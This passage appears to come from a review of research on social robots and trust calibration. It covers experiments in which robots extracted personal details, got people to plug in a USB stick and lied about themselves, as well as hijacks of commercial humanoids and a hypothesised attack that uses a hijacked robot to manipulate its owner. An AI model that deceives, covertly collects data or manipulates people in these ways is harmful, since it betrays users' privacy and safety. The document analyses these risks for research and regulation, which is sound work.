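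The researchers did not vary iCub's expressiveness, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a plain machine with the same questions and clues would have gotten less information. Wolfert and colleagues got similar results with Pepper in two very small studies. In one, five people chatted with the robot while a researcher was out of the room, and it extracted about one personal detail a minute, for example by turning a remark about cycling into a question about the person's first car. In the other, four different people thought the robot was training them as office cleaners. All four plugged a stray USB stick into a laptop when the robot told them to, and three opened a sealed envelope and showed the robot the contents. Wolfert and colleagues warn that these people may have been obeying the experimenter through the robot.

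There is a little more evidence that a robot's social behaviour helps it get information. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) cites a robot that persuaded people to share intimate information by first telling them "secrets" of its own, though a faceless speaker could do the same. The paper also cites MIT's Boxie, which learned a lot about people because it was "adorable and unthreatening".

A very lifelike body may add authority. In another experiment from Aroyo's thesis, an android copy of a famous Japanese professor made socially inappropriate requests. Most participants recognised that the requests were wrong, hesitated and then obeyed. They may have obeyed because of the professor's reputation rather than the android's lifelike appearance.

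### Robots that write their own arguments

These attacks were limited because someone had to write or choose each of the robot's lines. A robot that runs a language model can generate its own arguments. In *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) connected Pepper to GPT-4 and had 12 people allocate money to charities, lessons to school subjects and portions of a meal to ingredients. Pepper then argued for the option that had received the least, and the person could change the allocation.

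People moved in the direction Pepper suggested in 22 of 36 cases. Pepper was instructed to back the least popular option regardless of its merits, much like a robot serving someone else's agenda. One woman who said Pepper wasn't persuasive at all went along with all three suggestions. But the requests were small, typically 10 francs out of 100, and people's broader attitudes to the topics did not seem to change. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its choices without hearing an argument, so some people might have adjusted theirs anyway. Pepper used gestures with everyone, so the study can't show whether the gestures made a difference. With 12 people, the researchers rightly drew no statistical conclusions.

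A larger experiment found no effect of either a robot body or a caring tone. In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs*, Darwesh, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to volunteer to help a fictional young woman in financial trouble. Participants discussed the request with either Pepper or a voice chatbot on a laptop, both of which used a language model to speak in either an empathetic or a neutral tone. The table shows the average number of hours people offered.

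| | Empathetic tone | Neutral tone |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Chatbot | 4.6 | 3.0 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of an hour. Participants also rated the empathetic versions as no more empathetic than the neutral ones, so it barely tested displayed empathy. The experiment does suggest that a robot body doesn't make a language model much more persuasive.

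*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) summarises an online experiment in which 113 people took advice from a chat program. The program was more persuasive when it had information about the user or the topic, but instructions to act in an assertive, expressive way had no significant effect. If this holds for robots, the months of conversation a home robot has stored may be a greater danger than its expressive manner, and iCub's chat shows how easily a robot can collect such information.

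Language models are already very persuasive without a body. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), based on 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, found that leading models changed political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did. A robot could presumably use the same arguments, but the study did not test robots.

An expressive robot can also mislead people when no attacker is involved. In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a participant asked a robot whether it was the one they had seen in a nearby building, and it said it probably was. The researchers had prompted its language model to make up facts about itself. Some participants also felt obliged to answer the robot's small talk.

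### Could a stranger take over a real robot?

Security researchers have taken over commercial humanoids several times. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a flaw in two humanoids, the G1 and H1, and two four-legged robots from the Chinese company Unitree. The flaw gave an attacker complete control, and an infected robot could infect others nearby without human action. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity as high, at 7.3 out of 10, in *CVE-2025-35027*. Speakers at a 2025 congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, reported that they could take over any G1 connected to the internet. They also unlocked movements that Unitree had blocked on consumer models.

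The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported two more flaws in August 2026, and nobody had verified which software versions fixed them. In October, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), a researcher found that he could access 13 million conversations from Energize Lab's small consumer robots, or about 190 per robot. Attackers could also have taken over the robots remotely.

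*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), an assessment of the G1, describes how an attacker could use a compromised humanoid to secretly collect data or attack other computer systems. The attacker doesn't need the owner's active help for either, but both are easier if the owner is happy to have the robot in the room.

The manufacturer may also exploit this trust. According to *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026), the design of Replika, a companion chatbot, includes "dark patterns", which are features that use people's biases to push them into things they don't want to do. A robot maker could do the same by making the robot look disappointed when its owner tries to cancel a subscription, and security updates would not prevent it.

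### Three kinds of deception

In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher (2020) distinguishes three kinds of robot deception:

- **Deception about the world.** The robot gives a false impression of something outside itself, as when the Harvard robot claimed to work for a delivery company that did not exist.
- **Deception about abilities or states it lacks.** The robot seems to have a feeling or skill that it does not have. BERT2's sad face after it dropped an egg is an example, if people took it to show regret.
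- **Deception about abilities or states it hides.** The robot conceals something it can do or is doing. iCub's small talk concealed the fact that it was collecting answers to security questions.

Critics of social robots complain most about robots that seem to have states or abilities they lack, but Danaher argues that this is not really deception. He considers hidden abilities more serious and compares them to betrayal. This ranking makes sense for privacy, since a robot that appears to enjoy your company does less damage than one that secretly passes on what you tell it. The ranking fits physical safety less well, because a robot that seems able to carry hot oil but can't do so reliably may hurt someone even if it has no hidden abilities.

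In *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger (2019) use the term "dishonest anthropomorphism" for the way humanlike features can mislead people. For example, a robot could close its eyes or turn its head away while a camera in its chest keeps recording. People know from experience that someone with closed eyes can't see, so they relax. An attacker could use this expressive cue directly to deceive people, but not with a faceless robot.

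### Does it help to know that the display is artificial?

One reply is that users who know a robot's feelings are artificial aren't deceived and may still benefit from the display, just as people enjoy films without believing the characters are real. Most people who worked with BERT2 preferred the talking, expressive version, and care-home residents may find comfort in PARO whether or not they think it cares about them. Removing such displays to prevent a misunderstanding these users don't have would leave them worse off.

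This is a good defence of displayed feelings, but not of hidden abilities. Someone may know that a robot's smile is artificial without knowing who is listening. Knowing that iCub was a machine even made some participants less careful.

Knowing that a design is manipulative may also fail to change what people do. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research on screen interfaces in which users who recognised a manipulative design still said it had influenced them. *Knowledge Isn't Power* makes a related argument about informed consent, that robots confuse people's expectations of living things and machines because they are machines that act as if they were alive. A person who agrees to live with an expressive robot may be unable to predict how they will respond to it after six months.

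### What researchers have shown, and what they infer

The table lists the main attacks and the evidence for each.

| Attack | Evidence | Was expressiveness varied? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting through a locked door | Shown in 72 encounters at Harvard and about 32 in Ghent | No |
| Collecting personal details | Shown with 61 people (iCub) and 5 (Pepper) | No |
| Encouraging a small bet | All 37 people gambled, but with no comparison group | No |
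| Getting people to use a stray USB stick | Shown with 4 people | No |
| Changing small decisions with a language model's arguments | Suggested by a study of 12 people | No |
| Taking control of a commercial humanoid | Shown by security researchers on the machines themselves | Not applicable |
| Using a hijacked robot to manipulate its owner | Inferred | Not applicable |

The last attack combines elements that researchers have shown separately. In the experiments with people, the research teams controlled their own robots, and participants had usually known the robot for less than an hour. An owner who has lived with a robot for months might trust it far more, but might also notice sooner that something was wrong because they know its usual behavior. Pepper lost much of its influence when it began to interrupt and argue badly, so a clumsy attacker could give themselves away, though one who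 kept the robot's usual voice and manner would be harder to spot.

Researchers could test whether expressiveness makes people easier to exploit by giving them either an expressive robot or a plain one for several weeks, then having it make a request that a careful person should refuse. Participants would need to agree beforehand that they might be deceived.

Even a low success rate could be enough for an attacker. Someone who controlled 68,000 robots could make the same request through all of them at once. If one household in a hundred complied, that would be 680 households.

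## How can a robot's display be tied to what it can do?

A display helps people judge a robot only if it changes with the robot's chance of success. The best evidence that this can work comes from a simulated scouting robot with a faulty camera. People appear to have followed more of its good advice and less of its bad advice when it told them how confident it was. Some other remedies raised or lowered trust without helping people choose when to rely on the robot. Nobody has measured how the rest affect reliance.

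### Leaving out humanlike features

Pagliarani and colleagues argue that a robot's looks and manner should fit its role and abilities. Liu and colleagues worry about humanoids in particular, because a humanlike body leads people to expect understanding and social skill that the robot may not have.

Neither paper tests whether a plainer robot helps people calibrate their trust, and the compliance experiments suggest that the effect would be limited. People kept working about as long for a converted vacuum cleaner as for a small humanoid, and everyone in the main Georgia Tech experiment followed a robot without a face. Pagliarani and colleagues also cite a caregiving study in which one brief interaction with a soft gripper raised participants' trust in robots, so a maker that removed the face but kept the padded body might change little.

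A plain robot's appearance also gives no clue about how reliable it is. Suppose that a friendly face adds ten percentage points to people's estimate of a robot's success rate. Removing the face then lowers their trust, but it improves calibration only if the face was making them overestimate the robot. If they would accurately judge a robot that succeeds 77.5 per cent of the time without the face, the face lifts their estimate to 87.5 per cent, above the 85 per cent threshold in the earlier examples, and removing it prevents a bad decision. But if they would put a 90 per cent robot at 80 per cent without the face, the face corrects their estimate, and removing it leads them to leave a useful robot switched off.

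Matching each feature to a fact about the robot would be more useful than removing features. Pagliarani and colleagues want an arm to look and feel as soft as it really is on contact. A thin padded sleeve over a stiff, heavy arm would break this rule, even on a robot with no face.

### Telling people the limits first

It is easy to warn people that a robot makes mistakes, but the evidence on whether this helps is discouraging. Most people in the Merced experiment still changed their minds when the robot disagreed with them, despite such a warning, and people rated a toy robot higher after using it when it had been described modestly than when it had been described flatteringly. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, people received an explanation before they used a machine. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, think the explanation more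 or less served as an excuse when the machine proved unreliable.

Another weakness of a general warning is that it applies equally to every job. It may make an owner more cautious, but it doesn't help them decide which tray to carry themselves. A notice with measured success rates for separate tasks, such as 95 per cent for cups and 60 per cent for full pans, would let the owner use the robot for cups but not for full pans. This is the functional specificity that Lee and See describe.

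Pagliarani and colleagues propose going beyond notices with "capability onboarding", a structured first session in which users experience the robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. They point out that drivers of partly automated cars currently learn what the system can't do by watching it fail in the first few drives.

An onboarding session would have to include whatever makes that particular robot fail, such as wet glasses, poor light or awkward handles. In ten ordinary jobs, a robot that succeeds 77.5 per cent of the time will fail at least once in 92 per cent of sessions, so its owner will probably learn that it makes mistakes. But a robot that succeeds 98 per cent of the time will complete all ten jobs without a mistake in 82 per cent of sessions, and its owner may leave more confident than before. If the maker picked only easy jobs, the session would make the robot look more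 reliable than it is.

One session may not be enough either. Pagliarani and colleagues note that a software update can improve a robot without changing the opinion its owner formed in the first session, or the hardware can wear out while months without trouble make the owner more confident.

### Stating uncertainty in words and numbers

A robot can also report how uncertain it is about each task. Most research on this has studied AI advice on screens. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews some of it and reports that hedged answers made users less confident and less likely to accept the advice, but no more accurate. Hedging can thus lower trust without improving calibration, as people can come to doubt everything, including the right answers.

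Confidence scores worked somewhat better. In a study by Zhang and colleagues that the same review describes, people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, as they should. Their decisions still didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. This suggests a limit on any uncertainty display, since a warning helps little when the person has no better option. Home robot owners often have one, because most people can do a task like carrying a pan to the table themselves.

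People also give more weight to what they have seen than to what a machine reports about itself. The review cites Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that stated confidence affected whether people believed an answer was correct, but that the accuracy people had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. This protects people from a robot that overstates its abilities if its failures are frequent and visible. But a long run of successes can also lead people to discount an accurate warning before a rare failure.

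*Uncertainty on Display* (2025) found a similar problem with self-driving cars. Pedestrians trusted a car more when it displayed its confidence explicitly, and more when its confidence was high. The two effects did not interact, so there was no sign that the display made people's trust depend more closely on the car's confidence. In interviews, 12 participants said they would trust a car more if it communicated its uncertainty, some because this suggested honesty. Eight said they would trust it less, and four said it would help only if the confidence was high.

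The people who valued honesty may have inferred too much from it. A car's report of 20 per cent confidence may be accurate, but a pedestrian should still wait on the kerb. One participant made roughly this distinction, saying the text increased trust but a figure like 20 per cent raised questions about what the car was doing.

### Hesitation and posture

Movement can show doubt without a screen or a voice. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) designed four ways for a robot arm to approach an object. They based the movements on how far the arm commits to moving towards the object and how much of its movement is for checking its surroundings. In the confident approach, the arm moved directly and paused once. In the hesitant approach, it paused five times, drew back five centimetres three times and moved with half the acceleration.

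Fifty-five people watched animations of the four movements and chose a description for each. Forty-seven recognised the confident movement and 34 the hesitant one, while 14 thought the hesitant arm looked fearful. When the researchers changed one feature at a time, drawing back had the clearest effect. Fifty-four of the 55 judged an arm that drew back five times to be more hesitant than one that drew back once.

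These are good recognition rates for a machine with no face. The task was easier than real life, though, because the four videos played side by side and the list of answers included the right ones. The arm also had no real uncertainty to express, and nobody had to decide whether to rely on it.

By a rough calculation, such a signal could turn an average loss into a gain. Suppose the earlier robot, which does equal numbers of easy jobs (95 per cent success) and hard ones (60 per cent), moves confidently before the easy ones and hesitantly before the hard ones. With the usual payoffs, an easy job gains an average of 2 and a hard one loses 5. If people let the robot continue only when it looks confident, and read it as well as the 55 viewers did, they let it do 85 per cent of the easy jobs and at most 13 per cent of the hard ones. They then gain about 0.5 per job, whereas people who always rely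 on it lose 1.5.

The example assumes that the robot knows which jobs are hard and that people act on what they see. The second assumption has some support. Van den Brule, Bijlstra and colleagues, in *Warning Signals for Poor Performance Improve Human-Robot Interaction*, ran two experiments in which only some participants learned that a robot's gestures predicted poor performance. Bector and colleagues summarise the result as better interaction and more appropriate expectations. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026) cites work by Hough and Schlangen in which observers could infer a simple robot's uncertainty more reliably when it was designed to show uncertainty through its actions. Both results look more like better calibration than a general loss of trust, but neither measures how often people avoided a bad decision.

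### Showing why an attempt failed

A robot that stops halfway through a job often leaves people unsure what it was trying to do. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, developed a way for the robot to show this through movement. When a cup is too heavy to lift, the robot keeps its hand on the cup and raises its elbow, so the rest of the arm makes the lifting motion that the hand can't.

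The method treats this as an optimisation problem. Let x be the point where the hand is stuck and y the point it should have reached. The program looks for a movement that keeps the hand at x and minimises

the sum, over the elbow, shoulder and base, of the mismatch between that part's movement and (y − x).

For a cup, (y − x) points upwards, so the elbow rises; for a shelf that won't move, (y − x) points forwards, so the whole robot leans in. The program also penalises jerky movements and rules out collisions. After some testing, Kwon and colleagues had the robot make three quick attempts, returning at a moderate speed after each.

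In one study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at a task. Half saw the robot make expressive movements, and the others saw it simply repeat the failed action. Of those who saw the expressive movements, 95 per cent picked the robot's goal correctly from four options, compared with 60 per cent of the others. They were also better at identifying the cause of the failure, such as a locked door or an object that was too heavy.

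The expressive movement helped people understand a real limit of the robot, but it is less clear that it improved the calibration of their trust. People who compared the two versions rated the expressive robot as more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it again, although both versions had failed at the same task. Kwon and colleagues hoped that understanding one failure better would help people predict the robot's success at other tasks, but they did not ask for such predictions. Someone who knows that a cup was too heavy for the robot should expect it to have trouble with a full saucepan but not with a spoon. Asking people to make predictions like these would show whether the movement had taught them anything about the robot's limits beyond that one failure.

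The method also covers a narrow set of failures. It works when something blocks the robot's hand, but not when the robot loses its grip or misidentifies an object. A robot has to detect that it is stuck before it can show why, so the robot that threw away a thermos in the experiment by Violette and colleagues could not have shown its failure this way.

### Explanations that helped, and some that only persuaded

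Wang and colleagues provide the best test of whether a robot's account of itself improves decisions. They analysed data from 140 people who each completed three online missions with a simulated robot. In each mission, the robot scanned eight buildings and declared each one safe or dangerous. The person then chose whether to spend about 30 seconds putting on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal and restarted the mission.

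One version of the robot was always right, while the other had a faulty camera and sometimes missed gunmen, so about one in six of its assessments was wrong. Some people received only the assessment, while others also learned how confident the robot was ("I am 78% confident about this assessment") or what each of its sensors had detected. The table gives the results for the faulty robot.

| What the faulty robot reported | Trust (1–7) | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
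|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment only | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Assessment and confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Assessment and sensor readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |

These averages make it possible to estimate how people treated right and wrong advice separately. Let e be the share of advice that is wrong, r the share of right advice that people follow and w the share of wrong advice that they follow. It is correct to follow right advice and to reject wrong advice, so

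advice followed = (1 − e) × r + e × w

correct decisions = (1 − e) × r + e × (1 − w).

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves e × (2w − 1). If e is one in six, people who received only the assessment followed about 78 per cent of the right advice and 57 per cent of the wrong advice. Those who also learned the robot's confidence followed about 96 per cent of the right advice and 28 per cent of the wrong advice. These figures are rough because people who died searched the town again and may not have faced exactly one error in six. At any error rate, though, the first group followed more than half of the wrong advice and the second group less than half.

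This is better calibration in practice, but a researcher who had only the trust ratings might have concluded that the explanations caused overtrust. With explanations, trust in the faulty robot rose almost to 6.39, the rating people gave the flawless robot when it offered no explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because it had become more useful, which is reasonable, since a robot is more useful when it signals its doubtful cases.

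The confidence figure helped because it could fall when the robot was wrong. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone might still pick up a threatening conversation, and the conflict lowered the robot's confidence in its mistaken assessment. A robot with only one sensor, and a faulty one, would have remained confident in its mistake. People who heard only the confidence figure could work around the fault, but they would not have known what to repair, because the figure gave no information about the camera. They still felt that they understood how the robot made decisions.

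Explanations can also persuade people without informing them. Nayyar and colleagues had a guide robot give one of four messages in a simulated evacuation. The robot had already taken everyone on a pointless detour, and a crowd was running the other way. In an earlier experiment with no message, 12 per cent of people followed the robot. The share was 22 per cent when it asked people to follow, 25 per cent when it added "because I am a robot", 32 per cent when it called itself an emergency robot and 44 per cent when it said it knew the closest exit.

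The two exits were equally far away, so even the most persuasive message gave people no good reason to choose the robot's exit. The reason "because I am a robot" was empty, and its effect was small enough to be due to chance. A longer message, in which the robot described its camera and its knowledge of the building, persuaded no more people than the short one and delayed them by about seven seconds. These explanations raised compliance, but the experiment had no reliable robot for comparison, so it can't show whether any of them helped people decide when to follow the robot.

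The two experiments differ mainly in where the robots' words came from. Wang and colleagues generated each confidence figure from the robot's sensor data, so it varied from building to building, whereas the evacuation robot repeated a script.

### When there is no time to explain

Seven seconds is a long delay in a fire, and people in danger may not listen at all. Alan Wagner, who worked on the staged fire at Georgia Tech, leads a project on this problem. Penn State's *No Time to Explain* describes a $500,000 grant from the US National Science Foundation that runs from June 2021 to May 2027. The project has three aims:

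- **Causes.** Wagner's team studies how an ambiguous situation, recent experience with a robot and the robot itself lead people to trust it too much.
- **Detection.** The team wants a robot to recognise from what it perceives that a person is trusting it too much.
- **Response.** The team is developing commands and explanations that improve calibration during an evacuation, including ways for the robot to assert authority.

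Detection looks like the hardest of these, because a person may follow a robot towards a blocked exit in the same way as towards a safe one. To tell the two cases apart, the robot needs to estimate its own chance of being right as well as read the person's behaviour. If it has that estimate, it could tell everyone when it is unsure, without needing to read their behaviour.

The third aim involves a tradeoff, because an authoritative robot may save people who would otherwise hesitate but also sends more of them the wrong way when it is wrong. A robot could use a commanding manner only for routes it has just checked. For other routes, it could say "I don't know this exit," which takes about two seconds.

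### A test for a new robot

A maker could find out whether a robot's expressive manner causes overtrust by testing an expressive and a neutral version, each at two levels of reliability. The body, the voice and the words of the advice would stay the same. The reliable robot might be right 95 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 60 per cent. Even the reliable robot has to give some wrong advice, so that the maker can see whether people follow it.

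Participants would give their own answer, hear the robot's advice, and then make a final decision that affected their pay. The experimenter would look at cases where the advice differed from the first answer, and count right and wrong advice separately. Suppose the results looked like this, with the same pattern at both levels of reliability. The last two columns use the payoffs from the earlier examples, which are a gain of 3 for following right advice, a loss of 17 for following wrong advice, and zero for not following advice.

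| Manner | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Difference | Average result, reliable robot | Average result, unreliable robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70% | 30% | 40 points | +1.74 | −0.78 |
| Expressive | 85% | 45% | 40 points | +2.04 | −1.53 |

The expressive manner raised compliance by 15 points whether the robot was right or wrong, and people were no better at telling the two cases apart. One measure of this ability, d′, which allows for the fact that percentages can't go above 100, rose only from 1.05 to 1.16. Few experiments could distinguish that from no change.

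The extra compliance raises the average result with the reliable robot and lowers it with the unreliable one. As with the commanding evacuation robot, people benefit from complying more only if the robot is above the 0.85 threshold.

If a robot's manner improved calibration, the rate at which people follow its advice might rise from 70 to 85 per cent when it was right and fall from 30 to 15 per cent when it was wrong. The estimates from Wang and colleagues' experiment have this pattern. A fixed friendly script is the same before good and bad advice, so it can produce this pattern only by making people pay closer attention.

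The test needs more people than most experiments in this field have had. If the share of people who follow wrong advice rises from 30 to 45 per cent, an experimenter needs about 160 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. This assumes that each person gets one wrong recommendation. With a robot that is right 95 per cent of the time, each person would need about 20 recommendations to get one that is wrong.

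*Sense and Sensibility* (2025) comes close to this design. It examines how a social robot's correctness and displayed certainty affect high-school students' responses. To look uncertain, the robot paused, tilted its head, half closed its eyes and pursed its lips. Before the main experiment, 59 people rated clips of the robot to check that its uncertain, neutral and certain displays came across as intended. A maker should do the same, because if people misread the display, a test can't measure the effect of the intended expression.

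Participants should also privately estimate how often the robot will succeed. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend comparing these estimates with the measured rate and reporting overestimates and underestimates separately. If half of a robot's users overestimate its success rate by 20 percentage points and the other half underestimate it by 20, the average error is zero, even though the first group may get hurt and the second may never use the robot.

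A test done in a single afternoon would still miss the case that Pagliarani and colleagues consider most important, in which a user has come to overtrust a robot after many uneventful handovers. The maker of a robot that people will live with would need to repeat the test after several weeks of ordinary use.

### What laws and standards require

None of the main laws and standards requires a robot's manner to match its measured reliability. Several deal with related problems, such as manipulation, and some require information that a display could use.

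The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, but the ban does not directly address a mismatch between a robot's display and its abilities. It covers deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, impair their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A robot whose confident voice persuaded its owner to hand it hot oil could cause such harm. But an injured owner would also have to show that the voice was deceptive or manipulative in the Act's sense, which would be difficult if the maker had only wanted the robot to sound pleasant.

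The Act's disclosure rule, which applies from August 2026, helps even less. It requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Hardly anyone will mistake a home humanoid for a person, and someone who knows it is a machine still doesn't know how often it drops things.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems are more relevant. They require providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions, and to design it so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The accuracy requirement addresses reliability directly, but through the manual rather than the robot's behaviour. A robot's housework software may also fall outside the high-risk category if it performs no safety function. Under the 2024 text, the rules apply from August 2026 to most high-risk systems and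 from August 2027 to those in products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

China's internet regulator has concentrated on emotional dependence. Its draft rules, published for comment in December 2025, cover AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. Providers would have to tell users that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take a break after two hours and avoid manipulating their emotions. The rules could well cover a companion robot's conversation. They address the attachment that Khan worries about, but would not stop a robot from sounding confident about a task it usually fails at.

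The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, comes closest to regulating expression. For machines that can change their own behaviour and act with some autonomy, it requires makers, where relevant, to ensure that the machine responds appropriately to people, for example through words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement. The machine must also communicate what it is going to do and why in a way that operators can understand. This would cover a robot arm that doesn't show whether it is about to hand over a cup, but the regulation doesn't require the machine to communicate how likely it is to succeed.

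International standards deal mostly with physical hazards. ISO 13482, the 2014 safety standard for personal care robots, also covers hazards from a robot's wrong decisions. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively, because cutting the power, the usual way to make a machine safe, can make them fall on someone. For industrial robots that work beside people, Bector and colleagues point out that the requirements in ISO 10218-2:2025 on speed, distance and contact force do not specify how a robot should communicate its intent or confidence.

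The HRI4Humanoids working group is trying to standardise the social behaviour of humanoid robots. Its survey, *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, asks experts for help with shared terms and technical specifications. It covers distance, touch, eye movements, pointing, body movements and facial expressions, voice, and timing. A standard sign of hesitation would fit into this list. Pagliarani and colleagues also want shared signals for a robot's abilities and limits, which people could learn once, like traffic lights, and then read on any robot.

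To make a signal trustworthy, a standard would have to specify when a robot may use it as well as its form, because the maker of a poor robot could copy a standard nod as easily as a smile. An independent laboratory would need to be able to check that condition. For example, the standard could allow a robot to nod only before the kinds of job at which it has succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time in testing.
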